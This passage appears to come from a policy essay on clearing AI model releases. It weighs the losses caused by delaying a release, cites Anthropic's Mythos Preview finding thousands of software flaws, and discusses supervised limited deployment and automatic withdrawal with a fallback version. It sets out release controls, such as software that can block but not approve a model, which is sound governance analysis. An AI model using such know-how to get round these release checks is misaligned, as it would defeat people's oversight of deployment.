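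The delay therefore causes losses, and for harmless products they outweigh the benefit of waiting. But a developer will tend to overstate them. Much of what one company loses by waiting goes to a competitor, so the public loses less than the company does. And if every developer waits, none falls behind the others.

Delaying a clearance can be dangerous when the model would protect people. Anthropic reports that in the first weeks of Project Glasswing its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software. Holding back a model like that could leave flaws for attackers to find. By June, though, repairing the flaws quickly enough was harder than finding them, so a later start might have done less harm than one would expect from the number found. A developer can also give such a model to a few defenders under close supervision while the officers consider wider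 use.

Automatic withdrawal has its own dangers, since a hospital may depend on the withdrawn system. The developer should keep an older version ready to take over and test the switch in advance. Once people are safe and the older version is running, restoring the new one is seldom urgent. Restoring it is a new approval, which can wait for a person even if software that can block releases but not approve them withdrew the system.
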